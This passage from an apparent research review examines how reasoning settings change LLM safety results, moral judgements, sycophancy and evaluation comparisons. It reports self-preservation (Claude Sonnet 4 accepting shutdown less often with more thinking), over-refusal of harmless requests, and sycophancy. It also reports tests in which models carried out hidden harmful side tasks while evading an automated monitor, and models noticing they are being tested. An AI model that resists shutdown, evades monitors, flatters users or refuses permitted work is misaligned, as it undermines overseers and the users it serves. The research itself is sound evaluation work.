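Harmful examples in the prompt had no such effect. Kaplan gave the original model 100 earlier exchanges in which it appeared to have offered harmful medical advice, then asked it 240 new medical questions. With thinking on, the model ran out of tokens more often and left 46 questions unanswered, but none of the answers it gave were harmful.

### Small differences in Claude

AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to harmful requests 98.45 per cent of the time in standard mode and 99.06 per cent with extended thinking. The margins of error overlap, so the true difference could be very small.

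A model can also become too cautious. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1, and that extended thinking raised the rate. In these two cases thinking made Claude slightly more likely to refuse, which helps with harmful requests but hinders legitimate ones.

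These differences are far smaller than Kaplan's, partly because Claude was already close to the limit on both tests. Kaplan found the largest gaps in models with damaged safety training, whereas the system cards describe models that Anthropic considered ready for release.

For more recent models, Anthropic also compares the API without a system prompt to its chat product, claude.ai. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both report that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how the models handled harmful requests. An outside tester could also compare the two thinking modes on Opus 5, but not on Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1.

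### Thinking as something to monitor

A second model can also monitor a model's thinking for signs of harmful behaviour. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to carry out a harmful side task during an ordinary job without an automated monitor noticing. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their thinking. When it couldn't, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 49 per cent.

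The models were still thinking in the second condition, so these figures don't show what happens with thinking off. Turning thinking off would leave the monitor with less to read, but it might also make the side task harder for the model. Monitoring also depends on the thinking reflecting what the model is doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes in its thinking, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

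### When a model writes that it is being tested

Models sometimes remark in their thinking that a question looks like a test. If they behave better when they notice this, a safety test will make them look safer than they are in use. This is especially a concern when comparing a model with thinking on and off, because a tester can read such remarks with thinking on but may have nothing to read with it off. For example, a model with thinking off may answer a programming task with only code, in which case the lack of a remark is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

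Two language models rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. But answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the others. The original Qwen model and the versions fine-tuned on medical advice mentioned being tested in 11 to 15 per cent of cases. With 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt, the figure rose to 75 per cent, but the answers to the self-interest questions stayed the same.

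Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), whose work Kaplan cites, tested the effect of such remarks on eight open-weight models. They used four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In the insertion test, they took thinking that didn't mention a test, added a sentence saying that this might be one, and had the model continue. For comparison, they inserted a sentence about the model's own thinking that had nothing to do with tests. When inserted about a third of the way through the thinking, the remark about a test had almost no effect on the answers overall.

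In the removal test, the researchers cut off the thinking just before the first remark and had the model rewrite the rest, up to 20 times, until it contained no remark. Many models kept making such remarks, often in all 20 attempts. The answers changed only slightly. Between runs that happened to contain a remark and runs that didn't, the share of any type of answer differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on the safety questions.

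The effect depended on when the remark appeared. A remark at the very start of the thinking made non-committal answers to the political questions 11 points more common. The models may settle on an answer early, before a later remark can change it.

Some models changed more than the average. On the political questions, gpt-oss-120b moved 26 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models became more non-committal. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the change on the safety questions. The models also gave few unsafe answers to begin with, so a remark could do little to make them safer. The study is therefore good evidence that writing "this may be a test" usually changes little by itself. It can't rule out that a model recognises a test without writing that it has, which could affect its answers in either mode.

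### A safeguard, or better help with harm?

Kaplan's results suggest that thinking works as a safeguard that protects users only while it runs. The results for Qwen3-235B suggest that thinking can make harmful help more useful. Both can be true, because the expected harm from a request depends on two things:

expected harm = P(the model helps) × average harm when it helps

Thinking may make a model less likely to help with harmful requests but make the help it does give more dangerous. It gives the model a chance to reach a refusal before it answers, but it also improves many answers that take several steps, as instructions for doing harm often do. Kaplan's classifier recorded only whether the model complied with a harmful request. The average risk scores in *SafeRBench* combine how often the model helped with how dangerous its help was. Separate figures for the replies that did help would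 show whether the 235B model refused less, gave more dangerous help, or both.

The evidence that thinking acts as a safeguard is stronger than the evidence that it makes large models more dangerous. Kaplan compared the same weights at several known levels of damage, and the results with thinking off worsened steadily as the damage increased. The mid-sized Qwen3 models also became safer with thinking, as did Claude Opus 4.1 to a very small degree. The evidence of greater danger comes mainly from one model, and the proposed explanation for it is untested. Still, more thinking doesn't always bring a model closer to the answers its developers want. For example, it made Claude Sonnet 4 less willing to accept being switched off.

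This kind of safeguard can fail even when nobody has turned thinking off. With adaptive thinking, the model may skip thinking when a request looks simple, and a harmful request can be short and simple. Kaplan found that a few hundred tokens of thinking gave most of the protection at 75 per cent harmful advice, so whether the model thinks at all may matter more than how long it thinks.

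## Does thinking change expressed values, moral judgement and tone?

When it thought more, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in fewer cases, and in Kaplan's experiment thinking hid most of the self-interest that harmful training had produced. Both results suggest thinking can change the values a model expresses. But models usually answer tests of values with a single letter, or a yes or no, and a model may favour one letter or word whatever the question. If thinking reduces that tendency, the result can look like a change of opinion.

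### A model that always answers B

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim gave nine models 18 Korean-language dilemmas with no clearly right answer, such as candour against care or loyalty against fairness. The models had to answer A or B. They were asked each question 40 times, with the labels swapped in half of the runs so that a preference for a letter would not count as a preference for an option.

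Because of the swap, a model that answers B every time picks each option in exactly half of the runs, so it looks neutral. The researchers call this position lock. They count a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter stays the same after the swap.

One dilemma sets fairness against the aggregate good. Claude Opus 4.8, used through Anthropic's subscription client, answered B in all 20 runs with one order of labels and in all 20 runs with the other. It therefore chose fairness 20 times out of 40. The study measures how one-sided a model's choices are with

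extremity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. Opus 4.8 scored 0 on this dilemma, the same as a model that had weighed the two options and found them equal. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose fairness 93 per cent of the time, which gives an extremity of 0.86.

Opus 4.8 locked onto one letter in 11 of the 18 dilemmas, a share of 0.61. The researchers then repeated the test through the API, with thinking off and with thinking on. The table gives the locked share, with the average extremity in brackets.

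| Model | Subscription client | API, thinking off | API, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.61 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.22 (0.64) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.50 (0.48) | 0.28 (0.79) | 0.17 (0.67) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 (0.77) | 0.11 (0.85) | 0.06 (0.76) |

### The client mattered more than thinking

Changing the client caused the fall from 0.61 to 0.39 for Opus 4.8. Thinking was off in both cases, and nothing else changed. The new client also accounts for the whole rise in extremity, and it reversed Opus 4.8's position on four dilemmas.

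The client's system prompt is the likely cause. When the researchers added a typical coding-agent prompt to their API requests, Opus 4.8's choices moved by an average of 17 percentage points. Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 85 of 720 runs without the prompt and in none with it. In an earlier set of refusals, the stated objection was that a single-letter answer would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. But the added prompt didn't reproduce the client's exact pattern of choices, so the link to the client's own prompt is unproven.

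The locked share was 0.39 with thinking off and 0.22 with thinking on, or seven and four of the 18 dilemmas, which is weak evidence that thinking had an effect. A model that chose at random would have a similar share. In 20 random answers, A is the majority answer with probability 0.412, and so is B, so the same letter would be the most common under both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² ≈ 0.34, or in about six dilemmas. Both seven and four are close to that. Opus 4.8 also thought in only 127 of 720 calls at maximum effort, and never on nine of the dilemmas, so most of the "thinking on" answers involved no thinking.

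Haiku 4.5 is a cleaner test because it thought in every call. It had little position lock to begin with, and its locked dilemmas fell from two to one. Its choices also became slightly less one-sided.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed the most. It stuck to one letter in all 18 dilemmas when a client left it too little room to reason, but in only four when it was accessed through the API and could reason. The client and the reasoning changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

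Won and colleagues claim that a locked answer measures a preference for a letter and so isn't evidence about values. They treat answers that follow the content as valid, but only for the conditions under which the model gave them. They don't claim that the answers with thinking on show a model's true values.

### More effort, same choices

The researchers also recorded Claude Opus 5's choices when they tested it at all five effort levels, using English versions of the dilemmas. They left the thinking field out of the request, as many developers do, and the model rarely thought at any of the levels.

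| Effort | Calls with thinking | Chose option A | Extremity | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `low` | 0% | 47.9% | 0.947 | 1 of 18 |
| `medium` | 0% | 48.3% | 0.961 | 0 of 18 |
| `high` | 3.3% | 49.2% | 0.956 | 1 of 18 |
| `xhigh` | 11.2% | 51.0% | 0.925 | 0 of 18 |
| `max` | 21.8% | 49.3% | 0.936 | 0 of 18 |

The extremity scores show that Opus 5 gave nearly the same answer every time on most dilemmas, at every effort level. The steady share of option A is weaker evidence because the researchers balanced the labels, so a model would choose A about half the time whether or not it had firm views.

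Even at `max`, so few calls involved thinking that any effect on the choices would have moved the averages only slightly. The test therefore shows what a developer can expect from raising the effort level on questions like these, but it is much weaker evidence about what thinking does when it happens.

How often a model thinks about the same dilemmas can also depend on the language. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 thought in 21 per cent of Korean calls and 78 per cent of English calls. Opus 5 thought in 68 per cent of calls in a Korean test that turned thinking on explicitly, compared with 22 per cent in the English test above.

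### Yes to "approve" and yes to "oppose"

A consistent model that answers yes when asked whether it approves of an action should answer no when asked whether it opposes it. Many models give the same answer to both questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang tested ten models on 20 established moral dilemmas, using about 1.35 million separate calls. Each dilemma offers one course that harms someone or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and another that follows the rule.

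Let p₊ be how often the model favours the greater-good course when it has to say yes to do so, and p₋ how often it favours that course when it has to say no. The yes-no bias is

b = p₊ − p₋

A model that always answers no rejects the course when asked whether it approves (p₊ = 0) and endorses it when asked whether it opposes (p₋ = 1), so b is −1. A model that always answers yes scores +1, and one that takes the same position under both wordings scores 0.

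Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off scored −0.91 when the question ended "yes or no". With the order reversed, Huang's figures imply a score of about −0.48. The average of the two, −0.70, is the model's bias towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of the word's position.

Yes-no answers from such a model reveal little about its moral views, so Huang also asked for ratings of how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the question with different scales and wordings. A model's stance on a dilemma is its average rating of the greater-good course minus its average rating of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to +1. As a check, Huang also collected free-text decisions from most of the models and had two other models classify them. These classifications agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

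### Steady ratings in Claude, a shift in GPT

Each row in the next table compares one model with itself. The last column gives the average change in stance over 18 dilemmas, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets. A positive number means a move towards the greater-good course.

| Model and change in setting | Median reasoning tokens after the change | Yes-no bias | Change in stance |
|---|---|---|---|
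| Haiku 4.5, off to 8,000-token budget | 639 | −0.74 to −0.42 | 0.00 (−0.07 to +0.08) |
| Sonnet 4.5, off to 8,000-token budget | 476 | −0.91 to −0.22 | −0.04 (−0.10 to +0.02) |
| Sonnet 4.6, off to `max` | 656 | −0.27 to −0.18 | −0.03 (−0.08 to +0.02) |
| Opus 5, off to `max` | 191 | −0.32 to −0.04 | −0.02 (−0.05 to +0.02) |
| Sonnet 5, off to `low` | 0 | +0.07 to +0.12 | +0.02 (0.00 to +0.05) |
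| GPT-5.5, `none` to `high` | 161 | +0.01 to −0.04 | +0.10 (+0.01 to +0.19) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, `none` to `high` | 229 | +0.01 to +0.11 | +0.19 (+0.03 to +0.36) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, `none` to `high` | 65 | −0.08 to −0.09 | +0.19 (+0.11 to +0.27) |

Thinking greatly reduced the yes-no bias in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5, which all had a large bias without it. This is the most dependable effect in the study. The Sonnet 4.5 figure is less precise than it looks, because the model often didn't reply in the required form with thinking off, and fewer than half of the matched sets of answers were complete. Still, the change for Sonnet 4.5 is far larger than its margin of error.

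Thinking doesn't remove every such bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the effect of word order but not the tendency to answer "no". It made GPT-5.4 mini less consistent, raising its bias from almost zero to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

Moral ratings barely changed in the four Claude models that did substantial thinking, but moved towards the greater-good course in all three GPT models. The evidence is strongest for Luna, whose average stance rose at each step from `none` to `low` to `high`. The intervals for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini only just exclude zero. Huang did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and a simulation suggested that intervals of this kind contain the true value about 90 per cent of the time instead of 95.

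An average can also hide large changes on single dilemmas. On the Medicine dilemma, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from −0.32 without reasoning to +0.67 at high effort, from mild disapproval of the greater-good option to strong approval. GPT-5.5's score on the Operations dilemma fell from −0.68 to −0.86. Reasoning therefore doesn't add a fixed amount of cost-benefit thinking to every judgement. The study has no comparable test for Gemini because it ran both Gemini models only with thinking at a high level.

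### When a firmer answer looks like a new opinion

Turning thinking on hardly changed Opus 5's ratings, but it did change the model's forced choices. When Huang had it answer A or B and balanced the labels, wording and order, its average choice moved from +0.07 without thinking to +0.35 with thinking, on a scale where +1 means always choosing the greater-good course. These answers alone would suggest that thinking had made the model much more willing to accept harm for a greater good.

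A more likely explanation is that Opus 5's answers became firmer. In both modes, its ratings leaned towards the greater-good course on 13 of the 18 dilemmas, sometimes by as little as 0.01, and against it on the other five. A model that turned every lean into a definite choice would average (13 − 5) / 18 = +0.44, even though its ratings were close to neutral overall. Huang's measure of decisiveness is consistent with this explanation, because Opus 5 switched much more sharply from one answer to the other as its ratings crossed zero when thinking was on.

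### How much thinking the settings produced

Sonnet 5 almost never thought at low effort, so its row in the table compares two nearly identical conditions, and its small change in stance is not evidence of how thinking affects stance. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5 per cent of calls and Luna in 60.5 per cent. With an 8,000-token budget and effort also set to `low`, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of only seven tokens.

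Yet refusals changed sharply at that budget. Two further dilemmas, both about a vet, led to refusals from several Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable rating in 240 requests about them with thinking off, and none at low effort. With the 8,000-token budget it answered all 240. Seven tokens of thinking leave very little room to reconsider a refusal, and at `max`, with far more thinking, the model again gave no usable ratings. The change may instead have come from the setting itself, since Anthropic inserts the thinking configuration into the prompt, or from a filter outside the model.

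Another complication is that the `max` row for Sonnet 4.6 may reflect the passage of time as well as the thinking. Huang collected the `max` answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behaviour had been changing under the same name. Between June and August, in matched requests through one client, its thinking at low effort fell from 279 characters to none. With thinking off, one measure of order bias roughly halved, while a measure of yes-no bias stayed exactly the same. Huang couldn't identify what caused these changes.

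### Comparisons between different models

Some differences between models are larger than any change thinking made on the same question. On a dilemma called Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the sacrificial choice for the greater good, with a stance of +0.99. Every other model was against it in every setting. Thinking changed Luna's stance the most, from −0.99 to −0.53. Huang read a sample of Gemini's answers and found that it argued for that choice before giving its rating, so the result didn't come from misreading the scale.

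Thinking can affect yes-no bias about as much as a change of release does. With thinking off, Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 and Sonnet 5 scored +0.07. Turning thinking on moved Sonnet 4.5 to −0.22, closing about 70% of that gap.

Haiku 4.5 also made more one-sided choices than Opus 4.8 in all three conditions of the letter test (through the client, through the API without thinking, and with thinking on). This comparison covers only two models and one set of dilemmas, and the models differed greatly in how much they thought when thinking was on.

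### Agreeing to please

A sycophantic model agrees with a user's stated opinion because the user holds it. A tendency to say yes is different. Luna, for example, tended to affirm whatever question it received, even with neutral labels in place of "yes" and "no", but no user had expressed an opinion for it to agree with. This tendency fell from +0.42 to +0.22 as Luna's effort rose from `none` to `high`. It also depended on wording. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with fully reworded questions at `none`, the tendency fell to +0.13 or less and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

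*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) follows sycophancy itself through a model's reasoning. The researchers tracked how strongly the model favoured the sycophantic answer over the unbiased one as the reasoning went on. They found four patterns:

- The model starts with a sycophantic lean, which grows stronger.
- It starts with a sycophantic lean but moves to the unbiased answer.
- It develops a sycophantic lean while reasoning.
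- It favours the unbiased answer throughout.

Sycophancy can therefore still change as the model reasons, after it has read the prompt. The study's subtitle states that reasoning "mitigates (yet masks)" sycophancy, but the third pattern shows that reasoning can also create it.

A test that reports only the overall rate with thinking on and off would miss much of this, because

change in rate = share of answers made sycophantic − share of answers corrected

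Suppose thinking corrected 12 sycophantic answers in a set of 100 and made eight others sycophantic. The sycophancy rate would fall by only four points, although 20 answers had changed. Comparing the answers to each question with thinking on and off would show both effects. Without such comparisons for current commercial models, the four patterns aren't enough to predict whether a particular release will flatter its users more or less with thinking on.

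### Politics, cooperation and tone

Moral dilemmas are a poor guide to political answers. Knecht and colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they asked political questions. An early remark about being tested affected the models' answers, which suggests that what a model writes in its thinking can influence them. But the models were thinking in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of turning thinking on.

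The dilemmas also don't test cooperation, because they have no other player whose choices the model has to anticipate. In an economic game, a player's best choice can depend on what the other player does, and a model might use its thinking to predict that. It could then cooperate more, to benefit from a lasting partnership, or less, to take advantage of the other player.

Answers that consist of a letter or a rating also can't show warmth, but Huang's data do contain one small change in style. Sonnet 4.6 was told to answer only with yes or no. With thinking off, it did so in every reply, but at `max` it put the word in bold with a full stop in about 35 per cent of replies. Huang's program at first rejected these replies. When he included them, the measured reduction in moral yes-no bias rose from 0.06 to 0.14, and its interval no longer included zero.

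Warmth has to be tested differently, by having people or another model rate full replies to the same messages without knowing the thinking setting. The analysis would have to account for reply length, because a short answer can seem cold even if its wording is friendly. Outside testers can't compare thinking on with thinking off in models that don't let them turn it off, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They can compare effort levels, but they would need to check the reasoning tokens in each reply.

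## Why can a changed default pass for a changed model?

When an old release runs without thinking by default and its successor thinks by default, a test that runs both with their default settings changes both the weights and the reasoning setting. The difference in results doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Splitting the difference

Let Y(m, s) be how often model m shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, under thinking setting s. A default-to-default comparison runs each release as it ships. For a change like the one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, it measures

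total change = Y(new, on) − Y(old, off)

Suppose an evaluator has tested two invented models in both modes and found these refusal rates:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 30% |
| New model | 36% | 20% |

The old model ships with thinking off and the new one with thinking on, and users see refusals fall from 40 to 20 per cent. To divide this 20-point fall between the new model and the new default, the evaluator can change one at a time, in either order.

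If the evaluator turns thinking on first, the old model's rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent, so the setting accounts for 10 points of the drop. Replacing the model, with thinking still on, lowers the rate from 30 to 20 per cent, so the model accounts for the other 10. If the evaluator instead replaces the model first, with thinking off, the rate falls only from 40 to 36 per cent. The model then accounts for 4 points, and turning thinking on accounts for the other 16.

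Both calculations are correct. They disagree because thinking lowers refusals by 10 points in the old model and by 16 in the new one. The difference between those two effects is called the interaction:

[Y(new, on) − Y(new, off)] − [Y(old, on) − Y(old, off)] = −16 − (−10) = −6

The total therefore has three parts: −4 for the new model with thinking off, −10 for turning thinking on in the old model, and −6 that appears only when the new model runs with thinking on. Those 6 points count toward the model's effect if the setting is changed first, and toward the setting's effect if the model is changed first. An evaluator could split them equally, giving −7 for the model and −13 for the setting, but this is a convention that no further test could show to be right.

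A default-to-default comparison can also miss a change. Suppose the old model has thinking off by default and the new model has it on. If the old model refused 40 per cent of requests with thinking off and 30 per cent with it on, and the new model refused 50 and 40 per cent, users would see a 40 per cent refusal rate from both, even though the new model refused 10 points more in either mode.

### Interactions in real models

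*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models interpret words such as "some". A person who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is logically true even if they all play. The researchers kept each model's weights fixed, changed only the thinking, and recorded how often the model chose the everyday reading over the literal one.

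Thinking lowered the rate of the everyday reading by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 51 in Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 17 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The effect also seemed to reverse between versions of openPangu-Embedded-7B. Thinking raised the rate by 14 points in version 1.0 and lowered it by 13 in version 1.1, though the interval for version 1.1 just reaches zero. An evaluator who used the effect measured on version 1.0 to correct the score of version 1.1 would probably have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

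The amount of thinking also affects the model's answers, so "thinking on" can mean several settings. Compared with thinking off, the everyday reading was 37 points more common when Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 128 tokens, and 22 points less common when they stopped it after 1,024. The model tended to favour the everyday reading early in its thinking and reject it later.

It is also risky to infer the effect of thinking by comparing different models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, scored 49 models on emotional-support conversations, including whether they knew when not to give advice. Their earlier comparison between models had suggested that reasoning made models worse at this. They then tested 11 models with thinking on and off, and none was significantly worse with it on. The average change was +0.17 on a 10-point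 scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to +0.57, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

The same study found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on holding back advice. GPT-5 reasons by default and GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, but the toggle results make it less likely that this difference explains the lower score. An average effect close to zero still can't rule out an effect in a particular model.

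### What else changes along with thinking

A new release can also change how a testing program must send requests and read replies. The table lists changes that Anthropic describes for developers moving from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.5, along with mistakes those changes could cause in an evaluation.

| Change | Effect on an old testing program | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| The output limit now has to cover thinking as well as the answer | Some answers end early or never start | Lower ability, or more refusals |
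| A thinking block can come before the text | The program reads the wrong block | Missing answers |
| Temperature and other sampling settings cause an error | The evaluator removes them for the new model only | Less consistent answers |
| The same text takes about 30% more tokens | The same limit holds less text | Shorter or unfinished answers |
| Longer notes between tool calls move into thinking blocks, which are empty by default | The program no longer sees the notes | A less communicative model |
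| Developers can no longer force the model to use a tool | The model may answer without the tool | Failure to follow instructions |

The first and fourth changes both leave less room for the answer under a fixed token limit. A limit of 1,000 tokens on Sonnet 5.5 holds about as much text as 770 tokens did on Sonnet 4.6, and any thinking has to fit within that limit too.

Evaluators often choose a low temperature to make answers more repeatable. If the old model was tested at a low temperature and the new one at the provider's default, the new model may seem less consistent for that reason alone. OpenAI also tells developers not to request token probabilities from its GPT-6 models unless reasoning effort is `none`. Some multiple-choice tests use these probabilities to identify the model's most likely answer. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't accept `none`, so evaluators would have to score its written answers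 instead, which can give different results.

Refusals can also change for reasons outside the model. Sonnet 5.5 has safety classifiers, separate checks that can decline a request, and they cover more categories than those on Sonnet 5. One category is requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply. An old test prompt that asks the model to show its reasoning might fall into this category, and the response would then count as a refusal even if the question was harmless. Developers can also have Anthropic retry some declined requests on Sonnet 5. If a test uses this option, some answers attributed to Sonnet 5.5 may come from Sonnet 5.

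Turning thinking off would not undo all of this, because the new tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and the classifiers came with the release and apply in either mode.

### From request to wrong score

An invented test shows how one of these problems can produce a false result. An evaluator asks Sonnet 4.6 200 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per response. It refuses 10 of them, or 5 per cent. The evaluator then repeats the test on Sonnet 5.5:

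1. The evaluator changes the model's name and removes the temperature, which would cause an error. The request still has no thinking field, so the model now thinks by default.
2. On 30 of the harder questions, the thinking uses all 1,000 tokens.
3. The API returns these 30 responses without an error. Each has a thinking block with no readable content and no text block. The response does indicate that the model reached the limit, but the program doesn't save that information.
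4. The program looks for text, finds none and records an empty reply.
5. The scoring rule counts every reply that doesn't answer the question as a refusal.

If Sonnet 5.5 also refuses 10 questions outright, the program records 40 refusals, or 20 per cent. The evaluator concludes that the new model refuses four times as often, although each model refused 10 questions.

Obvious checks could make this mistake more convincing. Repeating the test would give a similar result because the limit would be the same. Most of the missing answers would be to hard questions, so they could look like caution about difficult subjects. If the evaluator ran the new model without thinking before its replies, the extra refusals would disappear. That would seem to prove that thinking had caused them, but it would be part of the cause only because the limit was too low.

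The missing answers from DeepSeek-Reasoner in Hobor and colleagues' test had much the same cause.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Evaluators already had trouble separating these causes before thinking settings existed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. In another, they had to count the "happy numbers" in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

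They asked for the answers with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the change in percentage points.

| Task | Prompt | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | Direct | 59.6 | 51.0 | −8.6 |
| Prime or not | Step by step | 84.0 | 51.1 | −32.9 |
| Happy numbers | Direct | 27.0 | 32.0 | +5.0 |
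| Happy numbers | Step by step | 83.6 | 35.2 | −48.4 |

On happy numbers, the June version was slightly better with the direct prompt and much worse with the step-by-step prompt. Someone who tested only one prompt could have reported a slight improvement or a large decline, depending on which prompt they used.

The June version had mostly stopped writing out its working. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in both months, but on the prime numbers the average reply fell from 638 characters to 4, enough for little more than "Yes" or "No". This reasoning was prompted and appeared in the visible reply, so it is not an exact counterpart to a thinking setting. But the effect on the comparison was similar, because much of the apparent loss of mathematical ability came from a change in how much the model wrote before it answered.

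The format of the replies also distorted some scores. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code only, the share of its programs that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 per cent for the March version to 10 per cent for the June version. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the testing site from running it. Once they removed the extra text, the June score was 70 per cent and the March score was still 52, so the code had in fact improved.

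The opposite happened when GPT-4 answered questions through an agent program that searched Wikipedia. Its exact-match score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. But in at least one March example, the model found the right answer and the program rejected it for being in the wrong format, so some of the gain may have come from formatting.

Chen and colleagues found that 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for March and 7.0 per cent for June, so chance alone can't explain the change between versions.

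### Is a change in behaviour a loss of capability?

The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many readers took this drop as proof that the model had got worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study gave no evidence of lost capability, only of changed behaviour in response to certain prompts. Their full reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), explains that a model can have an ability without using it for a particular prompt. Developers regularly fine-tune their models, which can bring out or suppress an ability without repeating the expensive training that created it.

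After an earlier study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested it on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. On a test made entirely of primes, switching from one answer to the other looks like a large drop in accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that every version was equally bad at the task.

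Chen and colleagues' later version, with 500 primes and 500 non-primes, answers part of this objection. The March version still scored 84 per cent, well above the 50 per cent it would get by always giving the same answer. The two results are compatible because the tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which makes the task much harder. Chen and colleagues sampled from all non-primes in the range, more than half of which are even, and the March version could recognise an even number in a single step.

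The two groups also disagreed about whether the March model's written steps were real calculations. Both discussed its answer for 19997, which listed the primes it needed to check and then stated that none divided the number. Chen and colleagues considered the model's reasoning mostly sound in a sample of eight answers. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model's answers described checks it had not done. The 24-point gain from the step-by-step prompt suggests that the written steps helped on the revised test, at least with the easier numbers.

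Changing the thinking default can change a model's behaviour without changing its capability. If a provider turns thinking off and leaves the weights alone, scores may fall sharply even though the model could still solve the problems with thinking on. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 in the prompt to listen without trying to solve the person's problem raised its score for holding back advice by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual score. GPT-5 could evidently hold back advice but didn't do so by default.

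Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability. A product built around particular prompts may stop working, and knowing that a different prompt would restore the old result is little help to its owner.

### The same name, two months apart

A model's behaviour can also change even if its name and the request stay the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people who are developing delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders looked for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

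In early October 2025, the researchers tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` through the API and compared the results with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, an existing benchmark, on the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but by October helpful behaviour was more common.

The two sets of conversations came from separate runs, so a difference in the test could have caused the reversal. But results for GPT-4o were roughly the same in both months, which makes a change in GPT-5 the more likely cause. OpenAI says `gpt-5-chat-latest` points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so the company can replace the model without changing the name.

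If the developers on OpenAI's forum are right that this model doesn't reason, a change in the thinking default is probably not the cause here. Kirgis and colleagues list other possible differences between systems that appear to run the same model, including further training, system prompts and safety filters, but they couldn't tell which had changed. Evaluators can therefore also make the opposite mistake of blaming a thinking setting for a change that had another cause.

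The study also makes a two-by-two comparison that varies the interface instead of the thinking setting. The scores measure harmful behaviour per turn, weighted by severity, as judged by human graders.

| | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |

The newer model scored 10.75 points lower (lower is better) through the API but 5.14 points lower on the ChatGPT website, so an API test would have shown about twice the improvement that ChatGPT users saw. Each figure comes from only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact sizes of the improvements are uncertain.

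### Leaving reasoning effort unset as a code defect

In software engineering, a "code smell" is a programming practice that may cause trouble later, even if the program works now. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, May 2026) catalogues nine such practices in programs that use language models, including "Reasoning Effort Not Explicitly Set".

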